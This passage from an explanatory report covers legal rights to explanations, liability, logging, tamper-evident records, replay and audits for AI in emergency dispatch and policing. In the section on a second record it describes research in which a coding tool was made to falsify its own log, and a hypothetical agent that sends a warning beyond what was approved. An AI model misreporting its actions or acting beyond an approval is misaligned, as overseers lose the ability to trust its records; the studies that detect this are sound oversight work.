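Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

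The decision doesn't have to be fully automatic, so an agency can't refuse to explain it merely because a dispatcher made the final choice. Listing the words that lowered a caller's score wouldn't be enough, because the agency would also have to explain what part the score played in its decision.

The right is weakest when the system produces no output. If cardiac arrest software raises no alert and the dispatcher sends no ambulance, the agency could argue that the dispatcher relied on the call rather than on any output. The caller may be unable to disprove this.

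It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and the extra time for older systems covers the whole Act. An agency could therefore argue that it owes no explanations under Article 86 before December 2027, or before August 2030 for a system it already has.

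*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should contain enough information for the person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants deployers to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. The text of Article 86 includes neither requirement, though the first follows fairly naturally from how the Court of Justice has interpreted data protection law.

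### When advice counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Vendors of advisory systems can argue that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

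A lender refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the information, and said the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the lender was unable to give one and SCHUFA would not be required to.

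An emergency caller could be in the same position between a dispatch centre and a vendor. The comparison isn't exact, because a centre often runs the software itself, with the vendor working on its behalf. In that case, a court would ask whether the dispatcher actually reviewed the decision. European data protection authorities have long advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token review doesn't count.

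Acceptance rates alone don't show how much a system influences dispatchers. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers picked the model's choice 27 percentage points more often when they could see it, which is better evidence of influence. Copenhagen's alerts seem to have influenced dispatchers far less, so that system can more plausibly be called merely advisory. An agency that never tests its system with the advice hidden will find it hard to prove how much the advice affects decisions.

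If the score counts as the decision, the centre needs a legal basis for it, such as a national law with safeguards, and the conditions are stricter for health data. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe advised the Court in the SCHUFA case that this should include both the method of calculation and the reasons for the particular result.

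The Court settled much of this in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

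The law appears to require a faithful explanation, because the account must cover what was "actually applied". A surrogate model that matches the real one in nine cases out of ten may not meet this requirement. A counterfactual is safer if someone runs it on the software version that handled the call. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

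BEUC argues that this ruling should also determine what Article 86 requires. The two rights overlap, but the GDPR's wording concerns the logic of the processing, while Article 86's concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court could therefore reasonably accept less detail about the model under Article 86.

### Police data

When police use personal data to investigate crime or protect public security, a 2016 directive on law enforcement data applies instead of the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't include the logic behind them. Member states can limit access further to protect an investigation. An ambulance call will normally fall under the GDPR, while a burglary report may fall under the directive, even if the same centre answers both.

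Police systems can still strongly influence decisions. The AI Act Service Desk calls software that scores the risk of domestic violence a "classic example" of a high-risk police tool, because the scores affect who gets protection. Spain has used such a system, VioGén, since 2007. Officers can raise its score but accept it about 95% of the time, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation. SCHUFA's credit score counted as a decision under the GDPR because lenders relied on it, but a woman whom VioGén wrongly rated as low-risk would have to use the weaker rules for police.

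She might be able to ask a data protection authority to check her file. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), the authorities had refused a Belgian worker security clearance for a job setting up an event, because of past attendance at ten demonstrations. The worker asked the data protection authority to check the file and learned only that it had made the necessary checks. The Court of Justice ruled that a judge must be able to review that answer and examine the reasons and evidence behind it, even those the worker can't see. BEUC wrongly describes the case as one about a refusal to let someone join a demonstration.

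### Checking explanations against the law

An explanation can be clear and still give a reason that the law doesn't allow. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software to catch this in letters about CalFresh, California's food benefits. It works in four steps:

1. A language model helps turn the written eligibility rules into a fixed set of legal terms and logical conditions.
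2. The software stores the conditions that apply to every case, each linked to its source in the regulations.
3. It converts the agency's explanation and the facts of the particular case into the same terms.
4. A logic program looks for any way in which all these statements could be true together. If there is none, it identifies the smallest set of conflicting statements and the legal rule involved.

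They tested it on 50 cases about matters such as income, residency and student status, and report that it found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. All the cases came from published appeals, so the test can't measure how common such mistakes are in ordinary letters. A failed check also doesn't mean the decision was wrong, because an eligible person can get the right result for a badly stated reason.

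A dispatch centre could use the same method if its protocol is explicit. If the protocol gives top priority to anyone who isn't breathing normally, the software would reject a letter that admits the caller reported abnormal breathing but defends a low priority. However, it would approve any letter consistent with the protocol, even if the triage model had based the priority on the caller's accent. Because the software only tests whether the stated reason is lawful, a separate test would have to establish whether the model actually used that reason.

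### Compensation in the European Union

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue a vendor. It covers software, including AI, that enters the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless, only that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. These would still be very difficult to prove for a neural network, so the directive helps the claimant in several ways:

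- **Disclosure.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets but can require the vendor to present the material in an understandable form.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
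- **Presumed cause.** If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the connection.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it remains fully liable to them even if someone else's mistake, such as a dispatcher's, contributed to the harm.

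A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect software to catch every cardiac arrest, so a missed case isn't automatically a defect. But if a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must take into account any failure to do so. This would help a claimant more in a case about a cardiac arrest detector than in one about nurse-line prompts, because the prompts' vendor could say that their purpose is to spare ambulances for urgent cases.

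The directive doesn't generally cover an agency that only uses the software. Claims against the agency depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill this gap. It would have allowed courts to order vendors and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, a bereaved family has better legal tools against the company that built a triage system than against the public body that relied on it.

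### Federal rules and local immunity in the United States

The most detailed American requirements are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they got a waiver.

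The memorandum is an instruction from the president's budget office to federal agencies. A 911 centre belongs to a city, county or state, so the budget office has no authority over it. A federal department could attach similar conditions to a grant, and a city could adopt the rules voluntarily, but the memorandum by itself gives a 911 caller no rights against the city.

State law decides most claims over failed emergency calls. Many states allow claims against 911 centres and their staff only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, not ordinary carelessness. Courts in many states also hold that a duty to protect the public isn't owed to any particular person.

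Two cases about human errors show that liability for a mishandled emergency call can depend on what the call-taker said. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), women called the police while intruders were attacking their housemate. The dispatcher gave the first call too low a priority, and nobody sent officers after the second. The court ruled that the police owed the women no individual duty. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman near Buffalo called about a burglar, and the call-taker promised help "right away". But he wrote down her house number as 219 instead of 319 and assumed the wrong town, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an award of $800,000 because the county had promised help and she had relied on it.

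An automated voice that tells callers help is coming could presumably create the same kind of duty. The New Orleans agent's statement that 911 already knows about the accident comes fairly close to such a promise, at least for a caller reporting a different crash.

Federal civil-rights law also lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. It is better suited to police actions, such as an unreasonable arrest, than to missed calls. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Constitution doesn't generally require the government to protect people from private harm, so a late ambulance rarely violates the Constitution. Even when police violate someone's rights, officers have qualified immunity unless they broke clearly established law, and a city is liable only if its own policy, custom or seriously inadequate training caused the violation.

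Contracts can shift the cost again. Vendors commonly cap what they owe the agency, require its staff to verify every output, and sometimes ask the agency to cover claims that other people bring against the vendor. A caller hasn't signed the contract, so the cap doesn't normally limit what the caller can claim from the vendor. But if the agency agreed to cover such claims, it may have to pay what the vendor owes the caller.

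### The Detroit settlement

A lawsuit can also change how police use a system. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. State police had run a still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match. They warned in their report that the match was only an investigative lead. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

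The line-up repeated the software's comparison instead of checking it independently. The software searches for faces that resemble the one in the video, so an innocent person it finds will tend to look like the thief. A witness who compares the same two faces can easily make the same mistake.

Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to limit how its police use facial recognition. Police can't arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence connecting the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and review earlier cases, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

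Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit also put pressure on the department. She sued in August 2023 over being arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and within days the police chief announced limits on such line-ups. Williams received a settlement, but a federal judge ruled against Woodruff in 2025. A wrongful arrest can therefore help change the rules even if the person arrested gets no compensation.

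Detroit's rules apply only in Detroit. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 restricts police use of facial recognition and bars arrests based solely on a match. But in January 2025, the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without other evidence. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. If the police had needed independent evidence, they would have had to check his height or where he had been.

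### One misrouted call in two legal systems

Suppose a man calls for an ambulance because his 58-year-old wife is sweating and has jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. The software suggests referring him to a nurse line, and the dispatcher agrees within three seconds. An ambulance arrives 50 minutes later, after her heart has stopped, and she dies.

If this happens in an EU country, with software first sold in 2028, the husband can sue the vendor under the product liability rules and the public authority under national law. He could also ask for an explanation, but the GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died. Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person "subject to" the decision, and it isn't clear whether a widower qualifies, so the right may be least certain when that person has died. He would have a better chance of getting the evidence through a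 court order in the product claim.

One bad suggestion may not prove a defect. His case against the vendor would be much stronger if the vendor's tests showed that the software missed heart attacks more often in women, or if the software performed worse than promised. He would probably have to show that the authority was careless, for instance that its managers never checked what happened to people sent to the nurse line.

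In an American city, he would first have to overcome the state's immunity rules. He might have to show gross negligence, or that the dispatcher promised help and he relied on it, perhaps by not driving his wife to hospital. He could also sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product. Courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product, though a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in 2025. Some laws that protect 911 centres also cover companies that provide emergency communications. A triage vendor might claim that protection, and would certainly point out that the dispatcher made the decision.

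In both places he has to show that the software's suggestion caused the delay and that the delay caused her death. The first requires knowing what the dispatcher would have done without the software. For the second, doctors would estimate her chances of survival with and without the delay. If a prompt ambulance would have raised them from 10% to 40%, she would probably have died anyway, so he loses under the traditional American rule. Some states award partial damages for the lost chance, as French courts do.

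German law offers a different solution. In 2017 its Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which a home alarm service heard only moaning from an elderly customer and sent a security guard instead of an ambulance. The customer had had a stroke. The court ruled that after such a gross failure, the service had to prove that a proper response would have made no difference.

The evidence is in several hands:

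| Evidence | Probable holder |
|---|---|
| Recording of the call and the dispatcher's actions | Dispatch centre |
| Score, threshold and software version | Vendor, and perhaps the centre |
| Error rates for similar patients | Vendor, if anyone measured them |
| Waiting time and the patient's condition | Nurse line, ambulance service and hospital |

The European husband can get the vendor's evidence once his claim is plausible, and if the vendor doesn't produce it, the court presumes a defect. American courts can order very broad disclosure, but usually only after a claim survives the first attempts to dismiss it, and immunity often ends the case before that point. Any evidence disclosed may also stay private if the case settles, as the lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death did.

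## What records would let investigators reconstruct an automated action?

A court can order a vendor or agency to hand over evidence only if somebody recorded it. An event log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and software versions, and of what people did with the outputs. Engineers usually design logs to find bugs, but investigators have other questions. Starting from those questions is the easiest way to work out what a log should contain.

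| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | The readings, audio or picture it used, with a mark on any value the software filled in |
| Which version ran? | Identifiers for the model, its settings and the alert threshold |
| What did it put out? | The score and the alert, including scores too low to cause an alert |
| Who saw it, and when? | The times at which each person's device received and opened the message |
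| Who could have stopped it? | The people on duty who had the power to cancel, and how long they had |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Enough detail to run the decision again, and a record of what happened afterwards |

Low scores are easy to leave out of the records because nobody acts on them. But when software meant to detect cardiac arrest misses one, the low score is the only evidence of the mistake.

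Here is an invented log for a cancelled weapon alert at a school:

| Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04:10 | Camera server | Stores frame 88213 from camera 14 |
| 19:04:11 | Detector, version 4.2 | Scores frame 88213 at 0.71, threshold 0.60; opens alert 107 |
| 19:04:12 | Message server | Sends alert 107 to reviewers A and B and the principal |
| 19:04:50 | Message server | Principal opens alert 107 |
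| 19:05:20 | Review console | Reviewer A opens alert 107 |
| 19:06:02 | Review console | Reviewer A cancels alert 107, reason "food packet" |
| 19:06:03 | Message server | Sends cancellation to reviewer B and the principal |
| 19:06:30 | Message server | Reviewer B opens the cancellation |
| 19:17:15 | Phone system | Principal calls the school's police officer |

The log has no entry for the principal opening the cancellation. If the message server records every opening, the principal phoned the officer without having read it. Otherwise, the principal may have read it first. Public accounts of the Baltimore County case leave unclear whether the principal had read the cancellation before phoning. The times in the log also come from several clocks. If the review console ran two minutes slow, the cancellation would appear to come before the alert.

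### Tamper-evident logs

An agency that expects a lawsuit has a motive to change its log. It can't easily do so unnoticed if the log uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing one letter gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

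hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changed the recorded time of the reviewer's cancellation from 19:06 to 19:16, that entry's hash would change and no longer match the one used to calculate the next entry's hash. Anyone who recalculated the chain would find the mismatch. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Somebody with full control of the log could still recalculate every hash after the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that investigators can detect this only by checking the log against a copy of the latest hash that somebody else holds. A city auditor could hold one, since it would mean storing one short string a day. The paper's design also lets an agency erase old contents without breaking the chain, because the chain covers a hash of the contents rather than the contents themselves. A dispatch centre could therefore delete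 a caller's medical details when privacy law requires it and still prove that the call took place.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested such a design by altering or deleting entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against, but sealing entries in batches allowed that change to be detected too. The chain also couldn't expose an operator who kept two complete versions of the log and showed a different one to each side. Detecting that required outside copies of the hashes, which the team published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The whole system added about 48 millionths of a second per event, so a dispatch centre has no reason to reject such a log over speed.

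### A second record

A hash chain protects log entries against undetected changes after they are written, but it doesn't ensure that they were accurate to begin with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding tool falsify its own log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Reviewers also missed more than half of the changes when the team altered 115 records in one place each. The best language model noticed 49% and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched originals, while a human panel noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

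A second log, kept outside the tool, worked far better. It recorded everything that passed between the tool and the model, and the team checked each log against the other. On runs for which the team had fixed all the rules beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also exposed an ordinary fault in SWE-agent, a widely used tool. On 19 of 28 runs, its records looked complete but left out calls the model had made. None of the 16 agent frameworks the team examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

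These tests used programming tasks, but a dispatch centre could copy the method more easily than most organisations. The telephone company records when calls arrive and where they go, and the radio system records when crews leave. If the phone records show 212 transfers to a nurse line and the triage software's log shows 209, an investigator knows that the log is missing three.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) also shows that a claim about a system is easier to disprove than to prove. A city might claim that a dispatcher approves every transfer. If the log of approvals is complete, one transfer without an approval disproves this. To prove it, the city needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved transfer. If a storage fault destroyed an hour of approvals, nobody can tell whether the claim held during that hour, and the lost log is a separate failing.

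### Running the decision again

A good log lets investigators replay a decision with one input changed. Suppose a flood system sent no warning, and its software had filled in a reading for a broken rain gauge. Investigators would first run the original readings through the original software and check that they get the original score, say 0.22. Then they would replace the filled-in reading with a measurement from a nearby farm and run the software again. If the score rises to 0.41, above the warning threshold of 0.30, the filled-in reading explains why no warning went out.

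A software update can make it impossible to replay an AI system's decision if the vendor doesn't keep the old version. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six things that a replay needs: the exact model version, its full input, the settings that control randomness, what any monitor could see, the permissions and policies in force, and a way to recreate the surroundings, including the effects of other software. Its method grades each recorded decision as possible, partly possible or impossible to replay, without running anything.

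Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, which makes their outputs hard to reproduce. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system that dealt with this by logging the random choices along with the inputs. That works on a computer the agency controls, but on a vendor's shared servers, small differences in how the machines group their calculations can still change the answer.

Investigators can then compare how often the system makes the same decision with and without the error. For example, a triage model might give a call low priority in 700 of 1,000 replays with a faulty transcript, but in only 200 of 1,000 with a corrected one. At most 200 of the 700 low priorities would have occurred without the error, so the error accounts for at least 500 of them, or 71%. A court that asks whether the error more likely than not caused the low priority might accept this.

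Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested replay in a simulated back office for an online shop, using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. They restored the situation just before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one suggested by another model, and let the agent continue. They compared the result with a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action before continuing. On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points more than the placebo did. The team points out that an action could have rescued a run even if its absence didn't cause the failure. For example, a dispatcher's phone call might have saved a patient even though the problem began with the software.

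The researchers could restore every detail of the simulated shop. A real emergency is harder to reconstruct because early mistakes change the situation for later decisions. If a dispatch agent sends the last free ambulance to a wrong address at 2:00, it has none to send to a stroke patient at 2:10. If investigators correct the address in the agent's history but leave the ambulance across town, they create a situation that could never have occurred. In such cases, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends restarting before the mistake, or correcting the history and the surroundings together.

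An option that takes fewer resources is to feed recorded data to a newer model, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. An agency could use this to check whether an update would repeat an old mistake, but not to learn why the old model made it.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder. According to Jirotka's later summary for bidt, it would continuously log the system's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its inputs.

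Winfield, Webb and colleagues ran a small practical test of the proposal in February 2024, staging two incidents in a mock warehouse (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). A volunteer in a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps with lifting, got into a scuffle with a colleague and later fell while lifting a box. Two other volunteers, who didn't know the script, investigated. The recorder stored 12 values a second, and all of them had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They couldn't settle whether the wearer had pushed his colleague, because a fault had kept the muscle sensor data out of the log. The test suggests that such a recorder is useful, but a power cut is about the easiest fault to recognise, while a badly judged call priority would look like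 any other entry in the log.

The published specification also needs work before a dispatch centre could use it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, the draft standard by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), makes the field for a decision and its reason optional, so a recorder could comply without logging any decisions. The checksum on each record detects accidental damage but not skilled forgery. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders do this too, typically after 17 to 25 hours, but a crash is usually noticed at once. Nobody found Pamela Hogan for weeks, and by then a recorder like this could have overwritten the relevant records.

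### Investigating without blame

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a flight recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Aviation has had national investigators since 1915. They ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence, and they leave blame and compensation to others.

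*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same approach for robots, using why-because analysis. This method links events in a diagram and tests each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. In the invented school log, the principal would not have phoned without the decision to send unreviewed alerts to principals, so the diagram would link the two. The paper demonstrates the method only on a fictional accident.

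No-blame investigation depends on keeping what staff tell investigators confidential from managers and lawyers. A dispatcher who admits to accepting prompts without reading them gives the agency its best chance of fixing the problem, but the admission may also become evidence in a disciplinary hearing. Fewer people will admit such things if they expect punishment. However, a bereaved family may want this evidence, and an agency could use "learning, not blame" as an excuse to avoid accountability altogether.

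Aviation separates safety inquiries from those that assign blame, though European law lets a court release protected material if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. An emergency agency could separate its inquiries in the same way, giving the automatic log to both and reserving interviews for the safety inquiry, because the threat of punishment can make witnesses less candid but doesn't change what software records. However, the log also records what people do. If it shows that a dispatcher accepted a prompt in three seconds, a safety investigator might see a badly designed screen, while a lawyer might see negligence.

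No national accident investigator examines failures at American 911 centres, so the work falls to the agency itself, its local overseers or the courts. The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes of self-driving cars, but its remit is transport. In 2020, Winfield's team found that social robots also had no body comparable to Britain's air accident investigators.

### Logs for AI agents

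An AI agent that plans and uses other software needs a longer log, because harm may come from a sequence of steps that each looked reasonable. For each action, *Agent Flight Recorder* stores what the agent proposed, which rules it was checked against, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had used, which software versions were running, and which other agent had asked for the action.

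It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because this varies between model versions and vendors may forbid logging it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) instead includes the reasoning in its decision journals, along with every human approval, override and correction. Keeping the reasoning seems sensible as long as investigators treat it as a lead, since it often omits what influenced the answer. The framework has not been put into practice, and its office email agent is only an illustration.

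In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent emails a document after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The agent's log records the click, but the separate server that grants permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the click doesn't count as authorisation under the firm's policy. A flood-warning agent could create the same problem by asking a duty officer to approve a warning and then sending it to a larger area. To prevent this, the approval should cover the exact text and map and be stored in a system the agent doesn't control. The stored approval still wouldn't show whether the officer had understood the map.

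An agent's log should be auditable, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did, and legible, meaning that the people concerned can understand it. A complete log of 10,000 entries may be auditable but too long to be legible, and a clear summary can't be audited without the underlying records. Better structure helps somewhat with both. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety check on a harmful action, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of labelled fields returned only the correct match. The team planted the failures and chose the questions, so results in real investigations will probably be messier.

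### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For facial recognition at a distance, the logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked it. The Act has no such list for emergency call triage. Technical standards may fill the gap, but according to Zhao, the international and European standards on logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

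Vendors and agencies must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for reconstructing an action, because an injured person generally has three years to sue under the new product liability rules and may not learn for some time that software was involved. The Act has a better rule for serious incidents, which bars a vendor from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For listed uses such as call triage, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

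Since January 2026, a narrower law in California has required police departments to disclose when AI wrote all or part of an official report, and an officer to sign to confirm the facts. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, and record who used the software and which video or audio it worked from. A defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the draft and the final version to find out whether an error came from the software or the officer. But the law doesn't require a record of the software version, so investigators may not be able to replay the drafting. Vendors may not keep the drafts unless required to. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, report-writing software from the police supplier Axon, was designed not to store the original draft.

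### Incident databases

Public databases collect AI failures so that others can learn from them, but they rely heavily on news reports and so contain mainly the failures that journalists covered. The cancelled alert, for example, would probably never have become public if police had not gone to Kenwood High School. By contrast, the English health service receives more than two million safety reports a year, and airlines also investigate near misses.

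The databases are also weak on causes. The OECD's monitor calls an event an incident if AI "directly or indirectly" led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. Each page includes an AI-generated explanation of the label. *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* is labeled a hazard because no harm had been reported. The Seattle entry is labeled an incident because of delayed ambulances and the lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death, which came before the live prompts. Without the lawsuit, the entry documents no case of a prompt delaying anyone's care, and the reasoning used for New Orleans would make Seattle a hazard too.

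The monitor has a disclaimer that its contents should not be treated as the OECD's official views, but a researcher who counts incidents by label would still count the Seattle incident as a death linked to AI. The word "indirectly" adds to the problem because it covers almost any system involved in an incident. Why-because analysis would at least require someone to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

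## What can audits find, and what have they found?

An audit is a structured examination of a system or its use against stated criteria, by the agency itself or by outsiders. Investigators usually start from a known accident, whereas an audit can find problems that nobody has noticed yet. Many people, including Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management*, call for stronger audits, but "audit" can refer to at least four different exercises.

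| Kind | When | What the examiners see | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before use | Plans and the vendor's documents | Whom could the system harm? |
| Internal audit | During development | Code, training data and staff | Does the product meet the organisation's own standards? |
| Expert panel review | At any stage | Whatever the owner shares | What would people from several fields object to? |
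| Outside audit of results | After use begins | Alerts, decisions and outcomes | Does the system work in practice? |

An impact assessment, such as the reports that Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires, is largely a forecast. The department that wants the technology usually writes the assessment, before there are any local results to check.

### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people at Google, sets out a procedure for auditing a product before its launch. It illustrates the procedure with an invented consulting firm whose client wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

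1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the tool is for and whom it could affect, and look at how similar tools have done elsewhere.
2. **Mapping.** They identify and interview the people building it. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. Here, a missed case could leave a child dead, and false alarms could overwhelm staff and break up families.
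3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of where the training data came from, what the model is meant to do and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the developers write it.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the tool fail, starting with the most serious risks. For instance, they could run it on varied family profiles to see whether it has linked race or poverty with abuse.
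5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the firm's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. In the example, the firm may delay the project or cancel it.

Internal auditors can inspect training data and earlier versions of a model, which outsiders rarely see, and they can do it before anyone gets hurt. But they work for the organisation they are auditing and judge its product by principles it chose. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest. They also point out that engineers will want a pass mark, such as a maximum gap between two groups' error rates, and that setting one is difficult. Because the example is invented, it can't show whether a real firm would cancel a profitable contract on its auditors' advice.

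### An expert panel in Copenhagen

The Z-Inspection panel published its first findings on Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software in July 2021, when the software had already been in regular use for months. About 30 people took part, including philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists.

The experts first checked for conflicts of interest and decided what to examine. In workshops with the project's leaders, they then worked through how a call unfolds and what each person involved, including the patient's family, wants from it. The experts described possible problems in their own words. Four working groups then matched these to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, partly because the experts kept finding more to discuss and needed a way to stop. They ended up with ten issues, nine conflicts between values and five preliminary recommendations.

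The panel found that the software missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was not beside the patient, spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect. The software was not certified as a medical device, although the panel thought it very likely counted as one. An ethics committee had waived approval for the randomised trial, and only the dispatchers had given written consent. The panel learned all this by asking questions and reading documents, without examining the model's internal workings.

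To avoid a conflict of interest, Zicari and colleagues had no contact with the vendor. They reproduced the trial's results from anonymised data but couldn't run the software on new calls. Their limited access may explain a mistake in their first recommendation, which is to add explanations. They say these might involve the caller's tone of voice or breathing sounds, but by their own account the model in use works only from words. They also contradict themselves, writing in one passage that dispatchers helped to design the alert and in another that dispatchers had no part in designing the system.

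The panel was less independent than its distance from the vendor suggests. Two of the authors worked for Copenhagen's emergency service, one of them as leader of the AI project, and the paper calls the exercise both independent and a "self-assessment". The panel got much of its information through their involvement. DataEthics' *How to use the EU’s Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* rightly stresses that the result is not a certification. The panel had not yet carried out the step of verifying claims about the system, and it could not make anyone follow its advice.

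### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system from a company now called SoundThinking. Its software picks out sounds that might be gunshots, and the company's staff listen to each recording and decide whether to alert the police. Auditors in two cities compared these alerts with what officers found when they arrived.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined every ShotSpotter alert from January 2020 to May 2021. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), found that police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The report is unclear about the denominator. Police recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of the alerts, and the share among those was 10.9%. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the office as saying that the department's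 record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of whether the technology worked.

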